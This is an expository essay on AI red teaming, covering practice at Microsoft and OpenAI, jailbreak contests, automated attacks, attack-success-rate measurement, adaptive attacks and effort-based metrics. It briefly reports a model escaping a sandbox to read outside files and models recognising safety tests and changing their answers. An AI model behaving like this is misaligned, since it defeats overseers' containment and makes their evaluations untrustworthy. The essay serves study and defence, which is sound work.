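Developers have since published fuller accounts of their red teaming. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 operations by Microsoft's AI red team. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains how OpenAI uses outside testers. Both are companies' accounts of their own work, and neither measures how much the testers missed, but they are detailed enough to show how a similar exercise might go at the bank with the chatbot.

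The bank's team would start with a harm, such as a stranger learning a customer's balance, and work backwards to the ways someone could cause it. Microsoft recommends this order because it is more likely to produce findings that matter in practice. The team would also consider what the model can do. For instance, the team may not need to test whether a small model that knows little chemistry would help someone make a chemical weapon.

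Next the team chooses its testers. At OpenAI, staff first decide which areas to prioritise, then recruit outsiders who know those areas and may add others. The priorities for GPT-4 included natural science and cybersecurity, while misinformation and bias mattered more for the image generator DALL-E 3.

The testers also need a version of the system to attack. Testing an early model without safeguards shows what it can do, but the results may be out of date by the time training ends. The released product has all its safeguards, but the public is already using it. Testers looking for new risks usually get open-ended instructions, while those checking a known risk may get a specific threat model, which states who might attack, what they want and what they have to work with.

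Microsoft's testers found that simple attacks often worked as well as the mathematical ones that researchers favour, and real attackers mostly use simple ones. The weak point can also be ordinary software rather than the model, as with an outdated component in one product that processed videos. Testers don't always pose as attackers. To check an image generator for gender bias, they asked for pictures of people such as a secretary and a boss without mentioning gender. They sent each request 50 times, because the same words can produce different pictures, and labelled the results by hand.

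Microsoft describes every attack under the same headings. The bank's team might fill them in like this:

| Heading | What it covers | The bank's entry |
|---|---|---|
| System | the model or product under test | the chatbot and the account database it can search |
| Actor | the person the testers imitate, who may mean no harm | a thief posing as a customer's son |
| Tactics and techniques | the stages of the attack and the methods used | impersonation during a long conversation |
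| Procedure | the steps needed to reproduce the attack | the full conversation |
| Weakness | what made the attack possible | the chatbot can look up a balance before anyone logs in |
| Impact | the harm that could follow | a stranger learns the customer's balance |

OpenAI also asks its testers to rate the risk and explain the rating. These records serve much the same purpose as Weissman's Flaw Hypothesis Sheets.

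The team then has to decide whether what it found is a failure. This is harder than it was for Weissman, because a stolen administrator's password is clearly a problem. OpenAI compares each example with its policies, and if none applies, it has to write a new one or change its mind about how the model should behave. Testers found that GPT-4o, a model that can speak, sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice. That could help a fraudster, and it also broke OpenAI's simpler requirement that the assistant keep to its preset voice.

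Microsoft's red team only identifies problems, and the product teams fix them. OpenAI turns some findings into automated tests. For DALL-E 3, it had GPT-4 write many more requests like the testers' and checked whether the system refused or safely rewrote each one. This resembles Weissman's generalisation stage.

Developers now report red teaming in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions red teaming aimed at advanced cybersecurity and biology, and feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI said that it reproduces each reported jailbreak, fixes the problem and tests again. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. According to OpenAI's *Safety Overview GPT-6 Astra*, the company also tested that model against jailbreaks from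 earlier rounds. At OpenAI, at least, earlier findings now feed into later tests, as they should in a systematic field.

Anthropic likewise reported in June 2026 that its own staff and outsiders had attacked the safeguards meant to stop people using its models for hacking. In a later system card, it disclosed that an outside partner had seen its model Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox, a closed test environment, to read files outside it. Although the partner discovered the incident, Anthropic published its own assessment, rating it as low severity.

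The accounts set out which decisions a team has to make and roughly in what order, but leave most of those decisions to the team. They aren't detailed enough for separate teams to run the same test. Two teams could both follow OpenAI's steps, for example, and still choose different testers, threat models and attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues themselves list how to standardise the work as an open question.

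### Rival definitions

A 2023 US executive order called AI red teaming a "structured testing effort" to find flaws in an AI system, often in collaboration with its developer. That definition would cover almost any careful test. Microsoft's team defines it more narrowly, as imitating real attacks on a whole product, and leaves standard safety benchmarks to other teams. But it also imitates ordinary users who run into trouble by accident, so its work is not purely adversarial. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Red Teaming* quotes a panellist who considers the AI version "more holistic than traditional red teaming" because it includes safety and ethics.

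In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that most of this work starts too late and examines too little. They see red teaming as critical thinking about a whole project, starting before anyone builds anything. Their red team would include lawyers and managers as well as engineers, and would ask the bank whether it needs a chatbot at all and what the chatbot must never be allowed to do.

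The choice of definition matters when a company says that it has red-teamed its product. Suppose the bank runs a program that sends the chatbot thousands of machine-written attacks. The executive order's definition counts this as red teaming. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) defines red teaming language models as a manual activity, so its definition excludes the bank's program. Majumdar and colleagues would probably call it useful testing, but not real red teaming.

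Majumdar and colleagues are right that attacking a finished chatbot will not reveal that the bank should have built something else. Their complaint about a narrow focus on models is less fair to Microsoft, which also attacks the surrounding software. They define red teaming so broadly that it is hard to separate from good project management, and a bank hiring a red team under that definition would need to specify what work it was paying for.

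### How practitioners describe their skill

Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. They approached the people who were most active in online discussions of how to break language models, and asked each to suggest others. The group included staff from Microsoft and Google, academics, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Most were men. The researchers approached twelve people who were not men, and four agreed to an interview.

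The interviewees had no agreed name for what they did. Six called it prompt engineering and four called it red teaming, while others offered "alchemy", "scrying" and "spellcasting". The magical names were partly a joke, but they also acknowledged that the interviewees didn't know why their methods worked. One interviewee rejected the idea of having a toolbox, because people know what their tools do, and compared the methods to a pile of unidentified powders and potions.

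The red teamers relied heavily on intuition and experience. One spoke of making "snap judgments" about which techniques would work. Most hobbyists spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack. An attack that worked one week might fail the next because the developer had changed the model. The red teamers learned from one another through social media and group chats. Most had no organised way of recording what they had tried, although many thought they should have one. One had notes scattered across several apps.

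This describes a craft well, but the researchers had chosen people who were likely to work this way. They recruited from informal online communities when formal red teams for language models barely existed. Still, a professional red teamer in the group said their team had first tried an academic framework, then started over and done what everybody on Twitter was doing.

Later accounts from Microsoft and OpenAI show that companies have dealt with much of the record-keeping, but intuition has been harder to replace. Microsoft still relies on people to prioritise risks, design attacks that combine several weaknesses, and recognise kinds of harm that nobody has named yet.

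### What a review found, and what has changed

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six publicly reported exercises and 104 research papers and found no agreement on what red teaming means, what it should cover, who should do it or what to report afterwards. The exercises ranged from a single round to several. Hand-picked experts sometimes worked for months, while crowdsourced testers spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Specific examples of harmful behaviour were published from only three of the six exercises, and the full cost was not disclosed for any of them.

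All six exercises found problems, but none led the developer to withhold the model. The reports often gave too little detail for outsiders to tell whether the developer had fixed what the testers found. Feffer and colleagues concluded that presenting red teaming as an answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", a show of safety that protects nobody. They still saw some value in the exercises. Each had revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, which is a strong argument for keeping some of the craft.

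About two-thirds of the papers dealt only with harms that people may reasonably disagree about, such as hate speech. Fewer than a fifth dealt only with harms that the reviewers thought anyone would recognise, such as leaking private data. This may help explain why judging success is difficult. The bank's team would easily agree that a leaked balance is a failure, but might argue at length about whether a joke was offensive.

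Feffer and colleagues also listed questions that every exercise should answer, including which version of the model the team tested, what would count as success and who is responsible for repairs. Microsoft and OpenAI have since answered some of these publicly. Both have explained how they choose targets and testers, and OpenAI's recent reports describe retesting after repairs. But the companies still decide what to disclose. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) found that success still had no standard definition, so it remains hard to compare results between companies.

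### Ninety-nine papers and sixty-nine papers

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) compared research on red teaming in AI and in cybersecurity. It used 99 AI papers and 69 cybersecurity papers from an earlier review, and noted which stages of a test each paper mentioned.

None of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, in which the team and the client agree the scope and rules. Nor did any report scanning a system to identify its components, or analysing it for vulnerabilities before attacking. The cybersecurity papers covered the stages better, but none reported exploiting an AI component, which every AI paper did. Sinha and colleagues take these gaps as a reason to merge the two fields.

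The zeros are a poor guide to what red teams do at work. A researcher who breaks a public chatbot and writes a paper about it has no client to agree a scope with, while a commercial team might spend two weeks on the scope and publish nothing. Microsoft's attack on the video product began with a scan of the services it used, and OpenAI's account mostly covers what happens before the testers start. Microsoft has also attacked AI models and ordinary software in the same operation, so at least one company had already combined the two kinds of work.

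Papers are better evidence of what a newcomer can learn by reading than of what red teamers do each day. Someone who learned AI red teaming from those 99 papers would know many ways to attack a model but very little about how to plan a test for a client. Interviews are better evidence of daily practice, but they cover few people. *Organization Matters* (2025) is based on interviews with 17 red teamers from companies and universities, too few to show how common any practice is.

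### Thousands of amateurs and a few tired judges

The 2023 DEF CON contest attracted far more testers than any company could hire. Such contests can bring in people with languages and experiences that the developer's staff lack. Digital Government Hub's *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* describes a report that recommends much more public involvement of this kind, partly to hold developers to account.

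But a contest gives each person little time. Feffer and colleagues found that people with a time limit tended to concentrate on harms that were easy to produce, so more complicated ones could go untested. Adding more people doesn't help much if they all try the easy harms first. Anthropic's paid workers also had an incentive to start with the easy ones.

Contests also produce more reports than people can comfortably judge. At GRT 2, a second DEF CON event, judges worked nonstop through the weekend to assess every submission by hand, according to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming*. They could not leave the job to a program, because whether a response counts as a failure is often subjective.

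Another contest, HackAPrompt, avoided this problem by nearly always asking competitors to make a model produce the same set phrase, which a program can check for instantly. Inie and colleagues wondered, however, whether such an artificial goal had changed people's strategies. Fixing the goal in advance makes judging easy, but the contest then won't reveal harms that the organiser hadn't thought of.

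### What people and programs each catch

In automated red teaming, a program writes an attack, sends it to the model under test and passes the response to a judge, which is often another model. If the attack fails, the program can change it and try again. Microsoft's team now makes heavy use of its own free tool, PyRIT, to do this. A person can still choose the target and read the results.

The scale of red teaming has grown quickly. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, an older AI chip, to search for jailbreaks that would work on GPT-5.6 across many kinds of request. A single A100 would take about 80 years to do this. *OpenAI unveils GPT-Red to harden GPT-5.6 against attacks* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI also built a model specifically for red teaming and used it to train GPT-5.6 to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material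 that the model will read.

*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) gives the usual argument for automation, that manual work is slow, expensive and inconsistent. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) found that only 3% to 5% of the people attempting a set of AI security challenges used automation, but they succeeded 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for people working by hand. Automation did better even with techniques that seem to depend on human creativity.

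Those figures probably exaggerate the benefit, because the few people who wrote programs to help them may have been the more skilled attackers anyway. The study also suggests that combining human ideas with automation may work best, yet people who combined them succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for those who only automated. Perhaps people combined the two when a challenge was hard, but the success rates alone can't show whether they did.

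*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) used both human and automated attacks, and explains why it is hard to compare them fairly. Contest entrants range from experts to beginners who submit the same thing repeatedly, so their average performance makes human attackers look weaker than they are. A program may make thousands of times as many attempts as a person, but that doesn't make it a worse attacker if it finds more flaws in the same amount of time.

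The evidence is better on which kinds of problem people and programs can each handle. Programs can try many variations of an attack and repeat each one enough times to estimate how often it works, which few people have the patience to do. But CSET points out that an automated tool can't identify which failures its users should look for, and that it handles only certain kinds of input. A program that sends the bank's chatbot a million messages may never test the outdated software running alongside it.

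In January 2025, Microsoft found that automated judges worked well for simple questions, such as whether a response contained hate speech, but were less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons science, where it needed human experts. Models have since become much more knowledgeable, so automated judges can probably handle more now. But Ahmad and colleagues expected that as models improved, people would also need more expertise to tell whether an answer was dangerous.

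Developers therefore tend to use people to find a new kind of failure and programs to explore it, as OpenAI did with DALL-E 3. Handing the routine work to programs can also protect testers, since reading disturbing material all day can harm them. But *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* warns that careless automation could leave people fewer chances to develop their skills. The interviewees in 2022 had learned by trying easy attacks for fun, and programs now try those attacks first.

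## Can the results of AI red teaming be measured and compared?

Red teams that use a program to attack a model thousands of times and judge the replies usually report an attack success rate, the percentage of attack goals that a judge counts as achieved. If a red team achieves 5% of its goals against the bank's chatbot and 20% against a rival's, the bank will want to say that its chatbot is safer.

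In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue that comparisons like this often don't support the conclusions drawn from them. They worry less about small samples than about percentages that measure different things or measure the right thing badly, problems that running more attacks would not fix.

### What a clinical trial has to get right

Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. A doctor choosing between the treatments cares about future patients, so the percentages matter only as estimates of survival in a wider population. The doctor must also decide whether three-year survival is the right thing to compare, since the new treatment may have bad side effects.

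Chouldechova and colleagues draw two conditions from this. The first, which they call conceptual coherence, is that the underlying quantities must be worth comparing. Comparing three-year survival on the old treatment with two-year survival on the new one would not meet it. The second is measurement validity, which requires each percentage to accurately estimate the quantity it stands for. A trial that misrecorded which patients had died would fail this condition, however many patients it enrolled.

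What a red-teaming test measures depends on the threat model. Chouldechova and colleagues want testers to specify what counts as success, what range of harmful requests they are interested in, and what resources and information the attacker has. Cooper and Harper made pilots agree on the task before rating an aircraft for much the same reason. But an exact definition can still be useless, since testers could define an unsafe reply as one that contains the word "hibiscus" and measure it perfectly without learning anything about safety.

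### Best of 392 against one try

In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that their new attack method had a success rate of 0.89 against one model, compared with 0.31 for an established method. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the new method collected 392 responses to each harmful request, eight at each of 49 settings of the model. A program then chose the most promising response, and a judge assessed only that one. The established method collected one response per request.

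So 0.89 estimates how often the best of 392 tries succeeds, and 0.31 estimates how often a single try succeeds. If each try has the same chance p of working, and the tries are independent, then

chance of at least one success in K tries = 1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. The same attack could therefore score 1% or 98%, depending on whether researchers report the success rate for one attempt or for all 392 together. The established method had produced 500 versions of each attack during its search, so a fairer test would have tried 392 of those and counted a success if any worked.

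Huang and colleagues concluded that some settings made models more vulnerable. To check this, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on two models and took 49 responses to each request at every setting. The success rate for a single try stayed at about 20%, except at the settings that made replies most random. The best-of-49 rate, which counts a request as a success if any of its 49 responses succeeds, rose steadily as replies became more varied.

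Two models can have the same attack success rate for a single try but different rates over many tries. Suppose one model always answers two harmful requests out of ten and always refuses the other eight. An attacker succeeds with 20% of the requests, however many tries are allowed. Suppose a second model has a one-in-five chance of answering each of the ten requests on any try. Its single-try rate is also 20%, but an attacker with 49 tries at each request will almost certainly get all ten answers.

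### Asking again

If more tries can raise the score this much, an elaborate attack's success may come from the number of tries. Chu and colleagues compared 17 attack methods, allowing about 50 tries per request. Against one of the most resistant models in the study, the best method scored 0.88 and most of the others scored below 0.6. Chouldechova and colleagues later sent the same model the same 160 requests 50 times each, with no attack, and the score reached 0.83.

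These two figures show why anyone who presents a new attack should compare it with the plain request, repeated just as often. They do not show that the best method is barely better than repeating the request, because they come from different judges, and the 0.83 comes from a setting so random that some of the replies may have been nonsense that the judge misclassified.

In a later experiment, reported in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 plain harmful requests to a small open model, using the default setting of a popular program for running models. When they sent each request once, none of their three judges counted a success. When they sent each request 100 times, a judge that only looked for refusal phrases counted at least one success for every request. A stricter judge, itself a language model, counted at least one for half of them, and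 an author who informally read the replies put the figure at about 42%.

The model in that experiment is old and weak, so we can't infer much about current products from the percentages. But the bank's test, which sent each of 500 requests once, could miss failures in the same way, because a chatbot that refuses a request today may answer the same request tomorrow.

The number of tries can also change which attack looks stronger. In the same study, one method led another by 64% to 32%, but trailed it by 16% to 66% after the researchers changed how many responses each could use. They also changed how the first method searched, so they could not say which change mattered more. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting success at several numbers of tries. Readers could then distinguish a model that rarely fails on one try from one that withstands repeated tries.

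### When the judge makes mistakes

Two teams can agree on the requests and the number of tries and still get misleading results because of the judge. A judge can miss real successes and can also count harmless replies as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues express the effect in one formula, for the simple case of one try per request:

expected measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge recognises. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes.

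In their example, half of all attacks actually succeed against each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. For every 100 attacks, the underlying counts must be as follows.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that really succeed | 50 | 50 |
| Real successes the judge recognises | 38 | 45 |
| Failed attacks the judge counts as successes | 8 | 15 |
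| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |
| Verdicts that are correct | 80 | 80 |

The judge is more likely to flag System B's replies as unsafe than System A's, so System B looks less safe although both are equally easy to attack. Knowing that the judge is 80% accurate would not reveal this bias, even if someone had checked its accuracy on each system separately.

Judges treat systems differently in practice. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that their judges often misclassified one Claude version's safe replies as harmful because of their distinctive style. In another of their results, a rule-based judge scored an attack's success rate at 24% against one Claude model and 40% against a second. A language model judge scored the rates at 64% and 36%, so a customer's choice of the safer model would have depended on the judge.

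Nguyen and colleagues found a similar reversal among attacks. One of their eight methods had the highest average success rate, 96%, when the judge only checked for refusal phrases, but the lowest, 2.7%, with the stricter judge. The model had usually not refused, but it had often not helped either. In 31 of 50 replies the researchers read, it had only restated the request in English.

False alarms are especially troublesome when successful attacks are rare. Suppose a judge recognises 90% of successful attacks on the bank's chatbot and wrongly flags 5% of failed ones. If the true success rate is 1%, the measured rate will be about 5.9%, and most of the attacks counted as successes will actually have failed. If the bank then halves the true rate, the measured rate falls only to about 5.4%, and the bank's engineers might reasonably conclude that their repair had done nothing.

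Allowing many tries makes this worse, because each try is another chance for a false alarm. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies, at random, has a 64% chance of flagging at least one of 50 such replies. False alarms may account for some of the 0.83 score for repeated plain requests.

If the testers know both error rates, they can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

α = (measured rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

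For System B this gives (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ (0.90 − 0.30), or 0.5, which is the correct value. To learn the error rates, people have to label a sample of replies from each system and, where it matters, from each type of attack. Chouldechova and colleagues found that studies rarely report how well the judge did on each system. The labels also depend on people agreeing about what counts as harm, and Anthropic's reviewers in 2022 agreed only moderately.

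Attackers can also fool the judge by accident. A program that keeps changing its attack until the judge reports a success may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes without getting any real help from the model. *The Attacker Moves Second* therefore checked all of its successful attacks by hand.

### Requests that were not harmful

Chu and colleagues compiled 160 requests meant to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. Without any attack, models complied with between 31% and 52% of them on the first try, and with more than 80% in some categories. Either the models were remarkably unsafe or the requests were flawed.

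Chouldechova and colleagues judged many of the requests harmless. One in the "adult content" category asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. They also compared the ten requests about political activities with the text of OpenAI's policy. Answering one would clearly break the policy, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would clearly be allowed. Several asked whether the model could do something forbidden instead of asking it to do it, so a model that replied "yes, but I would need more information" might count as jailbroken.

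Chu and colleagues reported that attacks in this category succeeded more than 80% of the time, despite OpenAI's explicit ban. If only one request in ten clearly breaks the ban, OpenAI would have wanted models to comply with most of them. The detailed count covers only ten of the 160 requests, and the proportions may differ in the other 150. But the same 160 requests produced the scores of 0.83 and 0.88, and any harmless ones would have raised both.

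Differences in difficulty, like harmless requests, are a reason to distrust comparisons between types of harm. A model may score worse on crime than on hate speech because it is weaker there, or because the crime questions are worded in ways more likely to get past its safeguards. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate-level test in another. They would accept a comparison between categories of harm if the requests in each were a fair sample of what people actually send.

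Using an identical test everywhere, the usual remedy, does not solve these problems. The definition of harm has to stay the same, but the test requests may need to change. If a developer trains a new model on a published set of test requests, the model may do better on that set without being any safer. A bank that serves customers in English and French needs different requests in each language to measure the same risk.

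### Why a clean result cannot prove safety

Suppose a red team avoids all of these mistakes, attacks the bank's chatbot for a month and never gets it to reveal a stranger's balance. As with Anderson's tiger teams, the bank still can't conclude that nobody else will. Herley and van Oorschot describe this asymmetry in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*. People can observe a break-in, but to observe security they would have to see every attack that anyone will ever try.

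Herley (2016) points out in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that a claim that something bad will happen can never be refuted unless it comes with a deadline, because the bad thing may not have happened yet. Herley had used a six-letter, lowercase password at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble, but an expert who called the password insecure could still say that trouble would come eventually.

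Aviation's 3/n rule doesn't solve this problem. A thief looks for the request that works instead of sending typical ones, so the bank's bound of 0.6% never applied to thieves. The rule also assumes that trials are independent, but an attacker may learn from each refusal what to try next. The formula for repeated tries makes the same assumption, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that it may not describe an attacker who adapts.

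The rule works better for a single request that the attacker repeats word for word, because the tries are then much more alike. But the bound is weak unless the tester also repeats the request many times. If the chatbot refuses a request 50 times in a row, its chance of answering could still be as high as 6% per try. At that rate, someone who sends the request 100 times is almost certain to get an answer.

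Herley and van Oorschot reject the excuse that security cannot be a science, pointing out that biologists study germs that evolve and astronomers cannot experiment on planets. They want security researchers to state their assumptions and try hard to prove their own claims wrong. Spring, Moore and Pym, in *Practicing a Science of Security*, think many complaints that security is unscientific rely on a philosophy of science that later scholars have largely modified or rejected. They would rather ask why the research produces unsatisfactory results. Settling this dispute over what counts as science would not change a bank's difficulty with its clean test result.

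### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

Recent experiments show that the measured success rate of attacks can depend heavily on whether the attacker adapts to the defence. Many researchers test a defence with a fixed collection of known attacks, but real attackers can change their approach when one fails. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper by researchers including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, examined 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates close to zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For one defence, the success rate rose from the 2% reported on a fixed test to 96% with an adapted attack.

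They also ran a contest with more than 500 people, who between them succeeded in every scenario. An automated search succeeded 69% of the time on a selection of these scenarios. The comparison favours the humans because it sets everyone's combined results against those of one program. But it also shows that the program's failures were not evidence of safety, since at least one person succeeded wherever the program failed.

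Two studies from 2026 found the same pattern with other defences. In *Self-Evolving Defense*, a guard that stopped nearly all fixed attacks failed in about one episode in three once the attacker adapted. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* reports that some of the defences that looked strongest on a fixed test let through up to 50% of adaptive attacks.

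The second study's comparison is not quite like for like. The fixed test covered 420 cases, but adaptive attacks take a lot of resources, so the researchers ran them on only 40 of the vulnerable cases. They also reported the highest rate any attack achieved. Part of the gap therefore comes from choosing easier targets and reporting the best attack, and the rest comes from adapting.

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) followed an adaptive attacker attempt by attempt in eight combinations of model and defence. In all eight, the success rate on the attacker's first try was within seven percentage points of the rate on the fixed test, and it rose with further tries. A fixed test may therefore be a fair guide to how often an attacker who tries only once will succeed. The later rise could come from learning or just from having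 more chances, and repeating the same attack unchanged for the same number of tries would help distinguish the two.

The strongest defence in that study, which checks both the request and the reply, still kept the adaptive attacker's success rate 29 points below the rate for an undefended model. But the defences tended to fail on the same requests. Of the requests that got past one simple defence, 73% also got past another, so a bank that used both would probably gain less protection than it expected.

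According to AIAIAI.FYI's news page *AI safety*, models can also sometimes recognise a safety test and adapt their answers, and OpenAI says newer models increasingly do this.

### Stating how hard the testers tried

A clean result can't prove that a system is safe, but, as Weissman thought, it can help show what an attacker would need. Readers learn almost nothing from "no flaws found" and much more from a report that four experienced testers, who knew how the chatbot's safeguards worked, spent a combined 60 hours trying to get a stranger's balance and failed. Another team can prove the bank wrong about the difficulty by getting a balance in ten hours. Herley's point about deadlines applies here, because people can test a claim that sets a limit on time and effort.

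Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden tried to measure this in the 1990s. *Conference Report*, an account of a 1996 computer assurance conference, describes how they asked students to break into a system and recorded how long it took. The times roughly followed an exponential distribution with an average of four hours, which means that an attacker's chance of success in the next hour was roughly the same however long they had already spent.

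If that held for the bank's testers, they could adapt the 3/n rule to hours. With an average time to success of m hours, the chance of no success in t hours is e^(−t/m). This is 5% when t/m ≈ 3, so after 60 hours without a success, the bank could say with 95% confidence that people with similar skills, knowledge and access would need at least 20 hours on average.

This estimate is useful, but it describes only one attacker. If 100 equally skilled thieves worked separately, each needing 20 hours on average, the first would succeed after about 12 minutes on average and could tell the others how. Real attackers also learn as they work, so their chance of success probably doesn't stay constant. And the estimate won't apply to someone who invents a better method next year.

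The British government's testers now report effort in a similar way. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, though its testers found flaws in every system they examined. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours in the time needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules. A success rate would not have shown this progress, because the testers eventually succeeded against both models.

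In a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, the institute's researcher Xander Davies (2025) reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. But safeguards against biological misuse took five hours to beat when those against other harmful content took ten minutes, so a single figure for a whole model could badly mislead. Models that anyone can download were 15 times easier to break than those that companies run on their own servers. Davies also found that a model's general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well it resisted jailbreaks, and he attributed the improvement to engineering work on safeguards.

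Effort can also be measured in money. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to reliably get four leading models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for less than $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. Because FAR.AI tested all four under identical conditions, this is closer to a fair comparison than most published success rates. The comparison still depends on the judge making similar mistakes with each model, and "held" describes only the result of this test with these testers.

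Hours and dollars are imperfect measures of the effort an attack takes, since an expert can do far more in an hour than a beginner. *The Attacker Moves Second* deliberately set time and money aside because it aimed to test whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. That is the right standard for a developer who claims that a defence cannot be beaten. Most products only need to be harder to attack than the attack is worth, so for them it is more useful to know how much time and money an attack takes.

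### Does red teaming have to measure anything?

Many red teamers would say that these problems don't concern them, because their job is to find things that nobody knew about. Chouldechova and colleagues largely agree. Their argument excludes red teaming that only aims to produce examples of bad behaviour, and they note that Anthropic has called red teaming a "qualitative approach" that can come before automated, quantitative tests. Similarly, a doctor's report of one patient's dangerous reaction to a drug is valuable even without an estimate of how often the reaction occurs.

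This argument is a good defence of a team that reports how it got a stranger's balance, but not of a developer who uses the same exercise to claim that a new model is safer than the last one or that a repair worked. Those claims are comparisons, even if nobody writes down a number. If the testers found twelve serious flaws last year and four this year, the model may have improved, or the testers may have had less time.

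Discovery also has its own standards. Herley and van Oorschot complain that researchers who demonstrate an attack too often fail to say which belief it was meant to test. An attack is much more informative when it breaks something everyone thought secure than when it breaks something everyone expected to break. The UK institute has found flaws in every system it reported on, so another jailbreak should surprise nobody. A new kind of harm would be more interesting, as would a five-minute jailbreak of a model that had previously taken days to break.

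Relying on discovery alone also tends to make safeguards accumulate. Each new attack is a reason to add a defence, but no observation can show that a defence is unnecessary, as Herley points out about security in general. Each added safeguard may make the product a little worse. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* measured this harm as the rate at which a model refuses harmless requests. The defence that caused the fewest false refusals cut successful attacks by 11.7 points for each percentage point of extra false refusals, while the strongest defence cut them by only 2.9. A bank deciding whether the stronger defence is worth annoying its customers needs both numbers, which a list of jailbreaks doesn't provide.

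Even a team that only wants to discover flaws has to decide when to stop looking, and the overlap between testers' findings can help it estimate how many flaws remain. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by multiplying the sizes of two catches and dividing by the number of fish that appear in both. Suppose two testers work separately and each finds ten flaws. If nine are the same, the estimated total is about 11 and there are probably few left, but if only one is the same, the estimate is 100 and there are probably many more. The estimate will usually be too low, because both testers tend to find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones. The findings of the ten professionals who attacked the university network overlapped so little that an eleventh would probably have found more flaws.

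## Does AI red teaming belong to cybersecurity, and what standards is it getting?

A bank that wants its chatbot red-teamed could ask the penetration testers who already test its network, a firm that tests only AI, or researchers who study how technology affects people. Each group has a reasonable claim to the work. Abbott would call this a contest over jurisdiction. The outcome matters to the bank because the winning group will probably write most of the standards.

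### Forty years of software testing

In *AI Red Teaming* (2024), Jonathan Spring and Divjot Singh Bawa of CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, describe AI red teaming as part of the wider job of checking that software is fit for its purpose. Engineers have done that job for more than four decades, and Spring and Bawa warn AI evaluators to "avoid reinventing the wheel".

Much of their argument is that AI's supposedly special problems already existed in ordinary software. Ordinary software, like AI, can injure people. In 1986 a flaw in the Therac-25, a machine that treated cancer with radiation, led to several deaths. The flaw made the program run operations in the wrong order, and such faults are often hard to reproduce or to trace to particular lines of code. The software that brakes a car when a pedestrian steps into the road has to cope with situations its designers never saw,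 as AI does. Tiny changes in input can also have large effects in both. In 2021 a change of a byte or so could give an attacker complete control of a machine running NGINX, a popular web server.

These are good examples, but they show that the problems are old, not that anyone has solved them. The rest of the evidence is weaker. Spring and Bawa call all software "fundamentally probabilistic" and cite Rice's theorem, which rules out any general method for deciding whether an arbitrary program has a given property. That makes programs hard to predict in general, but not random, and people can still prove things about a particular program, as they did with seL4. For the history of software testing, they cite the Defense Department's Rainbow Series, but products certified under its best-known volume, the Orange Book, apparently withstood attacks no better than others.

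CISA also defines AI red teaming as evaluation by a third party. Under this definition, a bank could not count attacks by its own staff as red teaming, and most of what Microsoft's red team does would not qualify either.

### What security teams would bring

Sinha and colleagues go further than CISA in accepting that AI systems fail in new ways, but they see AI red teaming as a specialised development of the red teaming that security teams already do. Their main reason is that attackers take the easiest route. A thief will use a weakness in either a bank's model or its web server, so a red team that examines only one of them isn't imitating the thief. The parts also need to be tested together, because parts that are safe separately can be dangerous once connected. Security teams have also adapted to large changes before, including the spread of the internet and cloud computing.

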